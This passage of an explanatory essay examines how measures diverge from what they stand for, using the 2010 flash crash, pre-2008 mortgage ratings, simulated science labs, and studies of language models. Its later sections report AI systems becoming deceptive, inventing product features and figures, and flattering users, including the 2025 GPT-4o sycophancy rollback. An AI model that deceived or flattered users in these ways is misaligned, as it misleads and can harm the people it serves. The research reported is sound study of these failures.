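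Another objection, from the data company Nanex, is that the program never placed orders that would execute immediately. If so, it only waited for buyers, and it is harder to see how it pushed the price down. But a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, used data from Waddell & Reed itself and found that half of the sell orders were market orders, which accept the best price on offer.

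Aldrich and colleagues examined every change in the public order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, to the millisecond. They found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data, and built a simulation in which a large sell order in an already nervous market produces a similar crash. They also found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to carry a label, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. They couldn't establish whether the delays frightened traders away or were only a by-product of frantic trading.

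### Navinder Sarao's false orders

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with manipulating the E-mini market. He used spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. According to the CFTC (2016), his program kept four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps above the lowest asking price and moved them whenever the price moved. On 6 May 2010, these orders made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders on the book and were worth between $170 million and more than $200 million. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall.

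Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016. He admitted placing thousands of orders he did not intend to trade, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. In the civil case, the court found that he contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders on the day of the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. In their data, imbalances among orders as far from the current price as his had little or no relationship to later price movements. They concede that some programs may have been reacting to those orders. But they argue that even if the crash would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

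Sarao knew that one public signal was false because his own orders exaggerated how much people wanted to sell. Those orders had no bearing on whether the contracts counted in the volume figures were reaching buyers who would hold them, and nothing in the case suggests he knew that the contracts weren't. An inspector reading his program would have found evidence of fraud but not of the gap between volume and liquidity.

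### Whether inspecting one program would have shown the gap

An inspector reading the selling program's code would have seen that it ignored price. That is a good reason to worry about the program in advance, but the code didn't indicate whether volume was misleading at 2:45. In a high-frequency trader's program, the inspector would have seen many trades and small holdings, as on any other day. The exchange's safeguard came closer to detecting the problem, because it pauses the market when automatic sell orders are about to push the price outside a set range. It therefore responded to a symptom of vanishing liquidity, but only when the price was at its lowest.

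The traders had distributed knowledge of why volume had become misleading, since each knew only its own side of the hot potato trading. The exchange had nearly all the information, because its records linked every trade to an account. But like the model that drafts a press release from the hospital's figures, it seems not to have drawn the conclusion, even days later. CME Group's paper of 10 May cited the high volume of E-mini trading as a sign of liquidity and concluded that futures had been "providing liquidity when it was needed the most".

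The gap between volume and liquidity was easier to find than its cause. Volume and the nearest buy orders were both public, so any program that compared them could have detected that volume was rising as buy orders collapsed. Some trading programs may well have done so, in which case the gap was detected but not reported. Aldrich and colleagues note that analysts don't have the specifications of the programs that were running that day, so nobody can check. The flash crash therefore supports the pessimistic argument less strongly than the example of the five clinics, where no scheduler had enough information to find the gap without making assumptions about its neighbours.

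### What a more capable model could have inferred

A better trading model could have measured liquidity by how far each sale moved the price. Duffy (2010), the head of CME Group, told the Senate that sales of 1,100 contracts lowered the price by 12.75 points in a half-second just before the trading pause. That week, about 500 contracts were usually waiting at the best price. If the next price steps held as many, a sale of 1,100 would have used up the orders at two steps and lowered the price by half a point. The actual fall was about 25 times as large.

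The model would have had to choose its evidence carefully. Duffy also testified that the difference between the best buying and selling prices, another common sign of liquidity, stayed at its minimum for most of that hour. Late reports from the S&P 500 fund would have given the model old prices, and Sarao's orders would have distorted its view of supply. It might have discounted those orders after noticing that large blocks always moved away as the price approached. According to the criminal complaint, which the website BrokeAndBroker reproduces, the orders were changed more than 19,000 times in under two and a half hours.

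An earlier warning may also have been possible. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) used a measure of one-sided trading and found abnormal levels in the hours before the crash. But they already knew which day to examine, and a measure that flags a known crash may also give many false alarms on other days.

Only the large seller knew how many contracts it had left to sell, a number that mattered a great deal to anyone deciding whether to buy. A model using public data might have detected a steady seller whose pace followed volume, but after 35,000 contracts had been sold, the data would have looked the same whether 5,000 or 40,000 remained.

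How a model acted on its inferences would depend on whose money it was trading. If it were running Waddell & Reed's order, it would have good reason to slow down, because each sale was lowering the price of the next. If it were trading for a high-frequency firm, it might do better to sell first or leave the market, which would remove buyers when sellers most needed them. It would not have to warn anyone else in either case, so the gap between volume and liquidity could go unreported.

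## Mortgage ratings before 2008 and the evidence held in pieces

Buyers of American mortgage securities had several years to notice that credit ratings had become misleading, while traders in the flash crash had only minutes to notice the same about volume. Rating agencies gave their highest grade to thousands of securities backed by home loans, then downgraded most of them after borrowers began to default in large numbers in 2007. Lenders, loan reviewers, banks and the agencies had all handled evidence of the trouble beforehand, much of it in writing.

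### How a rating stood in for the risk of default

A lender that keeps a home loan loses money if the borrower stops paying. During the housing boom of the early 2000s, many lenders instead sold their loans to investment banks. A bank would pool about 2,000 subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) and sell investors the right to the borrowers' payments.

The bank divided that right into layers called tranches. Losses fell on the lowest tranche first and reached a higher one only after wiping out everything below it. Suppose the lower tranches make up 20% of a pool, and the sale of a foreclosed home recovers half the loan. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) points out that 40% of the borrowers could then lose their homes before investors in the top tranche lost any money.

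Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) graded each tranche, with AAA as the highest grade. The grade was a proxy for whether borrowers would repay enough for investors to get their money. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009, many investors preferred highly rated securities, and regulations encouraged or required some of them to buy only those.

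In 2006, Moody's gave AAA ratings to 9,029 mortgage securities, more than 30 every working day. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* quotes the commission's chairman as saying that they were worth $869 billion and that 83% were later downgraded.

A downgrade does not always mean that investors lose money. Foote and colleagues found that investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the AAA mortgage securities issued in 2006, because the lower tranches absorbed most of the losses. The ratings failed far more badly for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Banks built these by pooling 90 to 100 of the lower tranches, mostly rated BBB, from different mortgage deals. The agencies also rated the top tranches of CDOs AAA, and investors lost money on about 90% of those issued in 2006.

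### What a loan reviewer found

Banks usually had some of the loans in a pool checked before they bought it. Clayton Holdings, the largest American company doing this work, compared each loan file with the lender's own guidelines and any stricter rules the bank had added. *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Mehta, 2010) reproduces the sworn testimony of Clayton's former president, Keith Johnson, and one of its vice presidents, Vicki Beal.

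Clayton reviewed about 911,000 loans between January 2006 and June 2007. It found that 54% met the guidelines and another 18% fell short but had a compensating strength, such as the borrower's large savings. The other 28% failed. Banks accepted 39% of those anyway, which was 11% of all the loans reviewed.

The small samples mattered more than those waivers. Banks typically sent Clayton about 10% of a pool, and Johnson agreed that the banks did nothing about the other 90%. The following figures are for a pool of 1,000 loans and assume that the unreviewed loans were as likely to fail as the reviewed ones.

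| | Reviewed | Not reviewed | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans offered | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Below the guidelines | 28 | 252 | 280 |
| Removed by the bank | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Below the guidelines and kept | 11 | 252 | 263 |

The bank ends up with 983 loans, about 27% of them below the guidelines, compared with 28% before the review. If it had removed all 28 failures, the share would still have been 26%. The true share may have been lower, because some banks asked Clayton to review the loans that looked most suspect.

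Some rejected loans were also offered to buyers again. *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, describes a policy at the lender Fremont of putting rejected loans into new pools until they had been rejected three times. If each new buyer reviewed a random 10% of its pool, a loan rejected once had at least a 99% chance of being accepted in one of the next two pools.

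A failing grade did not mean the borrower would default. Beal testified that some failures were serious, such as an income that was implausible for the borrower's job, while others were as minor as a credit score of 640 when the guidelines required 650. Banks also set different standards. Clayton failed 35% of the loans it reviewed for Deutsche Bank, which had strict rules and accepted half of the loans that failed, but only 23% of those for Goldman Sachs. Moody's argued to the commission that a strict bank with many waivers could end up with safer loans than a lax bank with none. When the figures became public in 2010, Clayton complained that analysts had misread them, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (2010).

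Passing grades were unreliable too. Clayton did not check whether the documents in a file were authentic, so a borrower with a convincing false payslip could pass. Lenders were also loosening their guidelines during these years. The 28% therefore measures how often lenders broke their own rules, and is weak evidence of how many borrowers would default.

### Where the evidence stopped

Clayton gave its results to the banks that hired it, and the banks used them largely to negotiate a lower price for the pool. Clayton did not know which loans ended up in securities, so it could not have warned the investors who bought them. Johnson had looked through many prospectuses, the documents that describe a security to buyers, and knew of none that included Clayton's findings. A typical prospectus stated that "a substantial number" of loans might be exceptions to the guidelines, but attributed the exceptions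 to compensating factors. An employee who compared that statement with Clayton's report would have seen that the two conflicted.

Johnson also offered the results to the rating agencies. Clayton met S&P and Fitch in 2006 and Moody's executives in 2007, and suggested that they use the data to decide how much protection each top tranche needed. Johnson testified that all three thought the information would be wonderful to have, but that none adopted it. The data covered at most a fifth of the market, and an agency that used it would probably have lost business, because banks would have gone to rivals whose ratings were easier to get.

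The banks did respond when a finding could cost them money directly. If Clayton reported that a loan broke consumer protection law, most clients refused to buy it because they might be liable, but they negotiated if it reported that the borrower fell short of the credit guidelines.

Other people gave warnings inside their own companies. Quality control staff at New Century, once the second-largest subprime lender, reported severe errors and signs of predatory lending, and the company dissolved their department. Richard Bowen, who supervised loan checks at Citigroup, repeatedly warned executives that the bank was buying poor-quality loans. According to a Senate report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, analysts at Moody's and S&P knew about lax lending and rising risk. In an agency email quoted by Banker & Tradesman, an employee compared the situation to watching a hurricane move slowly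 up the coast from Florida.

These people could see that many loans were bad, but not necessarily how bad the whole market was. Even Clayton was slow to total its own results. Its staff graded a batch of loans for one client and moved on to the next, and Johnson testified that the company did not produce a report covering them all until 2007. Until then, the 54% figure was distributed knowledge within a single company. Nobody had hidden it, and anyone with access to the grades could have calculated it.

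### What securitization managers did with their own homes

Testimony given after a crash may not show what people believed before it. Witnesses know how it ended, and they may play down their earlier doubts if they face lawsuits over what they knew, or exaggerate them to seem perceptive. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) avoids this problem by examining what people in the mortgage business did with their own homes before the crash. A manager might sell doubtful securities to earn a bonus, but had no such reason to buy an overpriced house. A home is a large part of most owners' wealth, and the owner bears the loss if its price falls.

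Cheng and colleagues selected 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities from the 1,760 people registered for the securitization industry's main conference in early 2006. They included extra people from firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers. The analysts covered large companies other than homebuilders, worked at similar firms and also earned more during the boom. The lawyers worked outside real estate and matched the managers in age and location. The researchers used public records to track everyone's home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010.

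House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. A manager who expected the fall could have sold a home between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying another. The managers did neither, and the contrast was greatest in 2005.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners, 2005 | Managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
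| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

After adjusting for age and for owning several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that in 2005 the managers made 6.8 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts did, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The differences in 2004 and 2006 were smaller and could have been due to chance, as could the differences between the managers and the lawyers in all three years. The managers bought at an especially high rate in Southern California, where the boom and bust were much larger than in New York, though few people in the study owned homes there.

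Cheng and colleagues also compared each person's results with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. Trading reduced the managers' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than it reduced the analysts'. Managers whose firms issued and sold mortgage securities did about six points worse than managers whose firms invested in them. If the sellers had known that the securities would collapse, they should have done better.

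Bonuses are another possible explanation for the purchases. Among people who bought homes, the managers' average income rose by about $92,000 between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with about $58,000 for the analysts. But managers who expected the boom to end should have treated the extra pay as temporary and bought cheaper homes relative to their income. Instead, the average price they paid rose slightly relative to their income, from 3.2 to 3.4 times. These income figures come from mortgage applications and are rough.

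The study cannot rule out that some managers bet against housing in other ways, such as by short-selling homebuilders' shares, and a few of the 400 people could have foreseen the crash without changing the average much. It also tests beliefs about house prices in general, not about subprime loans, because the managers were not subprime borrowers. Someone could have known that a quarter of the loans in a pool broke the lender's rules and still have bought a house because they believed prices would keep rising. The home purchases are therefore compatible with Clayton's evidence, but they count against the view that people in the business foresaw a general crash and kept quiet.

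### Accurate forecasts with the wrong odds

Foote and colleagues argue that insiders mostly deceived themselves. In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated the losses on a pool of new subprime loans under five possible paths for house prices. If prices stayed flat, the pool would lose 11.1% of its value, and if they fell by 5% a year, it would lose 17.1%. Prices fell further, and by 2012 the expected loss on similar loans was about 22%. The analysts understood very well how the loans depended on house prices, but gave the worst path, which they called "meltdown", a probability of only 5%. They gave a combined 30% to two paths in which prices rose by at least 8% a year.

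Insiders also suffered many of the largest losses. Six of the ten institutions that had lost most by June 2008 both packaged subprime loans and owned companies that made them. Executives at Bear Stearns had put their own money into two of the bank's funds that collapsed. Together with the home purchases, these losses make it hard to believe that the industry as a whole knew what was coming. They don't prove that everyone was sincere, since a trader could collect several years of bonuses before the employer lost anything.

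How much investors could have known is more disputed. Kurt Eggert, a law professor who testified alongside Johnson and Beal, said that investors asked for details of the exceptions and were in effect told to take the securities or leave them. Foote and colleagues describe a market full of information, in which issuers published monthly data on every loan and investors could buy software that calculated how losses would pass through the tranches. Both descriptions can be true, because the public data recorded that a borrower had stated an income without proof, but not that a reviewer had found the income implausible.

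The CDO ratings are the clearest case of knowledge that stayed divided between groups. Mortgage analysts modelled individual loans, so they could calculate that a national fall in house prices would cause defaults across the country at once and wipe out the BBB tranches. CDO analysts worked separately and used past market data to estimate how often BBB tranches would fail together. Those data included no national fall in house prices, so the estimates were too low.

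Suppose a CDO contains 100 BBB tranches, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its top tranche is safe unless more than 20 of them fail. The chance of that is about one in 50 million if the failures are independent, but one in 20 if all the tranches fail together whenever house prices fall across the country.

At the Swiss bank UBS, mortgage analysts published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB tranches, while the bank issued CDOs made of those tranches and invested heavily in them. Foote and colleagues ask why the analysts did not warn their colleagues, and suggest that nobody may have listened to them or that they had little incentive to speak up. (Teams of language models also often fail to pool what their members know.)

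### What one diligent reader could find

A few outsiders did piece the evidence together. Michael Burry, a doctor by training who ran a small hedge fund, read dozens of mortgage prospectuses and skimmed hundreds more to find the weakest pools of loans. He then bought insurance that would pay out if those pools failed, and his fund made almost $1 billion. He had no access to Clayton's grades, but the public descriptions of the loans were enough. John Paulson, a fund manager who had never traded mortgages, made $15 billion from similar bets after a colleague compared recent house prices with their long-term trend. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness* describes how the investment company PIMCO stopped managing new CDOs, partly because loan quality was deteriorating.

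These cases support the reply that models that have read widely would represent the gap between a measure and reality. Burry found such a gap alone, though the pessimistic argument suggests that this might take a whole market, and a language model could read the same prospectuses much faster. Inside a bank, a model with access to both the reviewers' reports and the prospectuses could have found that they conflicted, and it would not have needed to forecast anything. At UBS, a model that read the work of both groups of analysts could have worked out that the CDOs would be nearly worthless if house prices fell. An inspector who examined only the CDO team's methods would have found a calculation that fitted all the past data.

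But the Lehman analysts had also read widely, and their predictions were accurate for any given path of house prices. They misjudged how likely each path was, and no document could settle that in 2005. Academic economists were still arguing about whether the boom was justified. Early defaults did not settle the matter either. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive defended the agency's record by pointing out that for several months the loans made in 2006 performed as it had expected.

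A model trained to predict mortgage records from the boom would have faced the same difficulty. For years, rising prices had let struggling borrowers sell or refinance, so a model could have predicted those records very well while treating a national fall in prices as very unlikely. It would then have described the danger much as the Lehman report did, as a large loss with a 5% chance. To do better, it would have had to give the longer history of house prices more weight than the recent records, as Paulson did.

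## How competition spreads bad methods that nobody chose

Competition can spread a bad method just because the method brings in customers. A rating agency that tightened its standards before 2008 would probably have lost business to laxer rivals, whatever its analysts believed about mortgages. Biologists call this selection. It requires only that methods differ, that the differences affect who succeeds, and that newcomers copy the successful.

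The biologist George Price put the effect into one equation. If w is the number of copies a method leaves and q is its quality, then exact copying changes the average quality by

Δq̄ = Cov(w, q) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of copies and the covariance, Cov, is negative when worse methods leave more copies. Suppose a careful lab has quality 10 and one imitator, while a careless lab has quality 6 and three imitators. The average was 8 among the two originals and is 7 among the four imitators. Nothing in the equation depends on what anyone knows or intends.

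### A hundred simulated laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a computer model to find out whether science could decline in this way without any dishonesty. The proxy is the number of papers a lab publishes, and the target is reliable knowledge. The model has 100 labs, and none of them cheats or adjusts its methods to get ahead. The labs test hypotheses, of which 10% are true, and they can differ in three ways:

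- **Power (W)** is the probability that a lab detects a true hypothesis. It starts at 0.8.
- **Effort (e)** is the care a lab takes to avoid false positives, on a scale from 1 to 100. It starts at 75.
- **Replication rate** is the share of a lab's studies that repeat published work. It starts at zero in the simplest version.

Careful work takes longer, so a lab begins a study in any time step with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. If the hypothesis is false, the study still gives a positive result with probability

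α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each step, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one with the most credit from publications founds a new lab. The new lab inherits its parent's methods, with a 1% chance of a small random change in any characteristic the researchers allow to vary. They ran each version 50 times, with a million steps per run.

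When Smaldino and McElreath held power at 0.8 and let effort vary, effort fell and false discoveries increased. The table shows why, using their formulas to give the expected output of one lab over 100 steps at three levels of effort.

| Effort | Studies | True findings | False findings | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5 | 3 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 6 | 14 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8 | 60 | 88% |

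The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one, so it is far more likely to have successors. It even makes more true discoveries, because it runs more studies and, in the model, carelessness doesn't reduce statistical power. Readers are harmed because they can no longer tell which papers to believe.

### Why replication did not stop the decline

Smaldino and McElreath then tried to keep effort from falling by rewarding replication. Journals published every replication, and each one earned half the credit of a new finding. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit of a new finding. Effort still collapsed, and requiring half of all studies to be replications only slowed the decline. Some careless labs happened to avoid a failed replication, and they published more than any careful lab. Because the most successful labs started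 the new labs, a few lucky careless labs were enough to spread their methods.

In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023), Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues rebuilt the model from its written description and confirmed the main results. They also found a coding error. The original paper reported that the replication rate rose slowly to about 8%, but in the corrected model it climbs to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then falls again.

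The rewards explain this rise and fall. At an effort of 75, only one in eight studies of a new hypothesis gives a publishable result. A replication always earns half the credit of a new positive result, so on average it earns four times as much as a new study. Once effort drops below about 3.5, more than half of new studies come out positive, so new research earns more than replication, ignoring the penalties for failed findings.

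By then, replication has also become a poor check, because the labs doing the replications are careless too. At an effort of 75, a false finding fails to replicate 95% of the time and a true one 20% of the time. At an effort of 1, those rates are 33% and 20%, so a failed replication is only weak evidence that the original was wrong.

A lab in this model would have trouble noticing the decline from its own files. At an effort of 1, it gets positive results in 68% of its studies. If it knew that only 10% of hypotheses in its field were true, it could work out that most of its findings must be false. Without that figure, it couldn't distinguish itself from a careful lab that is very good at choosing hypotheses, since a lab at an effort of 75 would have the same success rate if 84% of its hypotheses were true. Smaldino and McElreath note that nobody can yet calculate the true figure accurately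 for a real field. In the version of the model without replication, even the combined files of every lab may therefore not be enough to work out the gap between positive results and true findings, and someone would have to repeat the studies carefully to find it.

### Decades of published warnings

In 1962, the psychologist Jacob Cohen warned that most studies in his field had too little statistical power, often because they tested too few people. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011, and found that power did not improve over that period. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss a real effect of that size about three times in four.

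The gap between published findings and reliable knowledge had therefore been pointed out, but the methods survived anyway. The persistence of a bad method is weak evidence that its users don't know its faults.

The low average power of studies is also weak evidence that researchers are cynical. *Reproducibility of science* (Eisner, 2018) quotes a model in which researchers who try to maximise their career success run small studies with 10% to 40% power. The observed average falls inside that range, so we would expect it from researchers who calculate what will help their careers as well as from those who honestly imitate others. Smaldino and McElreath suspect a mixture of the two, but say that the evidence can't settle the proportions.

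Scientists interviewed for *Misinformation*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, named pressure to publish and competition for jobs as causes of bad research. One experienced researcher, discussing a retracted and allegedly fraudulent study, said, "I'm shocked that these two top scientists are shocked".

### Selection among language models

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues produced a similar decline in a population of AI agents (*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, 2026). Twenty copies of one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

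In one market, an agent paid 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid nothing for wrong answers but 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt replaced it. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and did not know the payment rule.

Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. Working through a problem takes tokens, and an agent that used the initial average of about 310 would lose 210 units a round and go bankrupt in its fifth round. Prompts with instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" therefore spread. In a third version, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, and accuracy drifted up to 67%, though with only ten runs this could be chance. Rewording the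 prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy by itself. Companies in Critch's Production Web could pick up harmful habits in the same way, by copying whichever competitors survived.

This design rules out strategy but not all knowledge. An agent that multiplies five-digit numbers without writing out any steps may well represent internally that its answer is a guess, though Pilgrim and colleagues did not test this. An inspector could have found the low accuracy by giving one agent a few problems. Testing one agent would not have revealed the decline from round to round, because no agent had any record of earlier rounds.

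### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) applied selection to texts written by two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. ("Moloch" is a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off.) For each item, a model wrote two versions of a sales pitch for a real product, a campaign statement for a real candidate or a social media post about a news article. It was told to be persuasive but faithful to the source.

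Twenty simulated people, each GPT-4o-mini with a different character description, then chose the version they preferred. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. If a winning pitch contained a made-up detail, the model learned to imitate that too, whether or not the detail had swayed anyone.

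El and Zou tested the trained models on new items and used GPT-4o to check the texts for problems. These are the results for text feedback. The paper counts "added figures", meaning numbers that do not appear in the source, as disinformation.

| Task and model | Share of votes against the original model | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
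| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Added figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Added figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Added figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Added figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most of the problems became more common, but the paper's headline figures make the increases seem more dramatic than they are. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. One post counted as disinformation gives a bombing's death toll as 80 when its source article says at least 78. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3% in sales became only 5.7% more deceptive.

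The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, misrepresentation and populist language still rose, but disinformation in the election task did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou had no control group of models trained on randomly chosen texts, so some of the changes may be side effects of the training.

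Experiments with human audiences make the pattern more credible. In El and Zou's experiment, people shown pairs of sales pitches preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56% of the time. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss politics with almost 77,000 people in the UK. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One method generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Such selection can change what people read without changing the model that writes the replies.

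### Telling ignorance from silence

El and Zou did not test what their models knew. The models had the source text when they wrote, so they could have recognised an invented detail by checking it against the text, but they may not have checked. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. It may have represented the claim as unsupported, or it may have written what is true of many watch cases. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication that settles this, but related studies suggest three ways to investigate it.

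One approach is to measure a model's beliefs separately from its claims. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants before and after training for user satisfaction. They estimated a model's belief from the probability it gave to each answer in a multiple-choice question. When an assistant's information showed that a product lacked a feature the user wanted, the assistant claimed the product had it 12% of the time before training and 68% of the time after. They found that the model had mostly stopped reporting the truth rather than become confused about it. If it had become confused, its beliefs should have become less accurate along with its claims.

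Researchers can also ask the models about their own statements. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bid for contracts and then revise their own strategies. Agents that revised freely became more deceptive, and afterwards they identified every deception that an auditor had found. Agents steered towards deception identified fewer, with Gemini 2.5 Pro recognising 67% and Qwen3-Max 70%. They may have been unaware of the rest or unwilling to admit them, and their answers alone can't show which. The agents in this study changed by reflecting on how to win, so we expect them to know more about their methods than agents shaped by blind copying.

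Researchers can also penalize false claims. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that AI merchants told to be honest still invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%. The merchants invented far fewer once complaints reduced their sales and a short note prompted them to reconsider why they had lost customers. Unless they stopped adding features to their listings, they must have been able to tell invented features from real ones.

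All of these methods test knowledge of individual claims. A merchant could recognise every claim it had invented and still not know that the whole market was becoming less honest. Testing for that knowledge would take a different experiment, such as giving an agent in Pilgrim and colleagues' market the records of earlier rounds and asking it to predict the next round's accuracy. If it predicted the fall correctly but left it out of its routine reports, it would have known about the fall without reporting it. If it could predict the fall only with every agent's records, the knowledge would have been spread across the agents until someone pooled those records.

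## Chatbot approval ratings and what they missed in 2025 and 2026

El and Zou used simulated people to pick the winning texts, but popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of real users who can do this. Users of ChatGPT and Claude can give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The companies treat these ratings as a proxy for whether the chatbot is helping people, and sometimes train on them. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that users had liked in trials. Researchers at Anthropic later found that users gave unusually good ratings to conversations that risked misleading them.

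### How ratings change a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ratings can influence training. The model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. If users like flattery and their approval carries enough weight in the score, the model learns to agree or praise too much, which researchers call sycophancy.

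A small example shows how a model can tip into it. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for popularity, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If popularity has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply wins when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w,

which means when w is more than 1/3. Now suppose w starts at 0.20 and three teams each make a change that raises it by 0.05. Any one change leaves the frank reply ahead, but all three bring w to 0.35 and the flattering reply wins. An engineer who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong.

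The trained model can then change what users want. When OpenAI replaced its flattering model with a less flattering one in August 2025, some users complained that the new one was colder and that they had lost a friend (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, New York Times, 2025). A company that trained on those complaints would push its next model back towards flattery.

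### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, combined several changes involving user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave a more specific explanation on 2 May: each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

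The update's results generally looked good when OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares their responses with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were more likely to come back every day. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

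OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that their hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which objected that the model validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI gave its favourable numbers more weight than its own experts' unfavourable impression.

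The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Complaints began almost immediately. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

But the previous version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. Since March, he had been receiving odd emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it can easily miss a fault that both share.

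OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, so the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. Most of the harm the Times describes built up over weeks or months, so the four days of the April update cannot account for it.

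After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some versions early. It also promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Its next default model, GPT-5, was less validating. The company also began to count troubled users, and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't show how many would have been ill anyway. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

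### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

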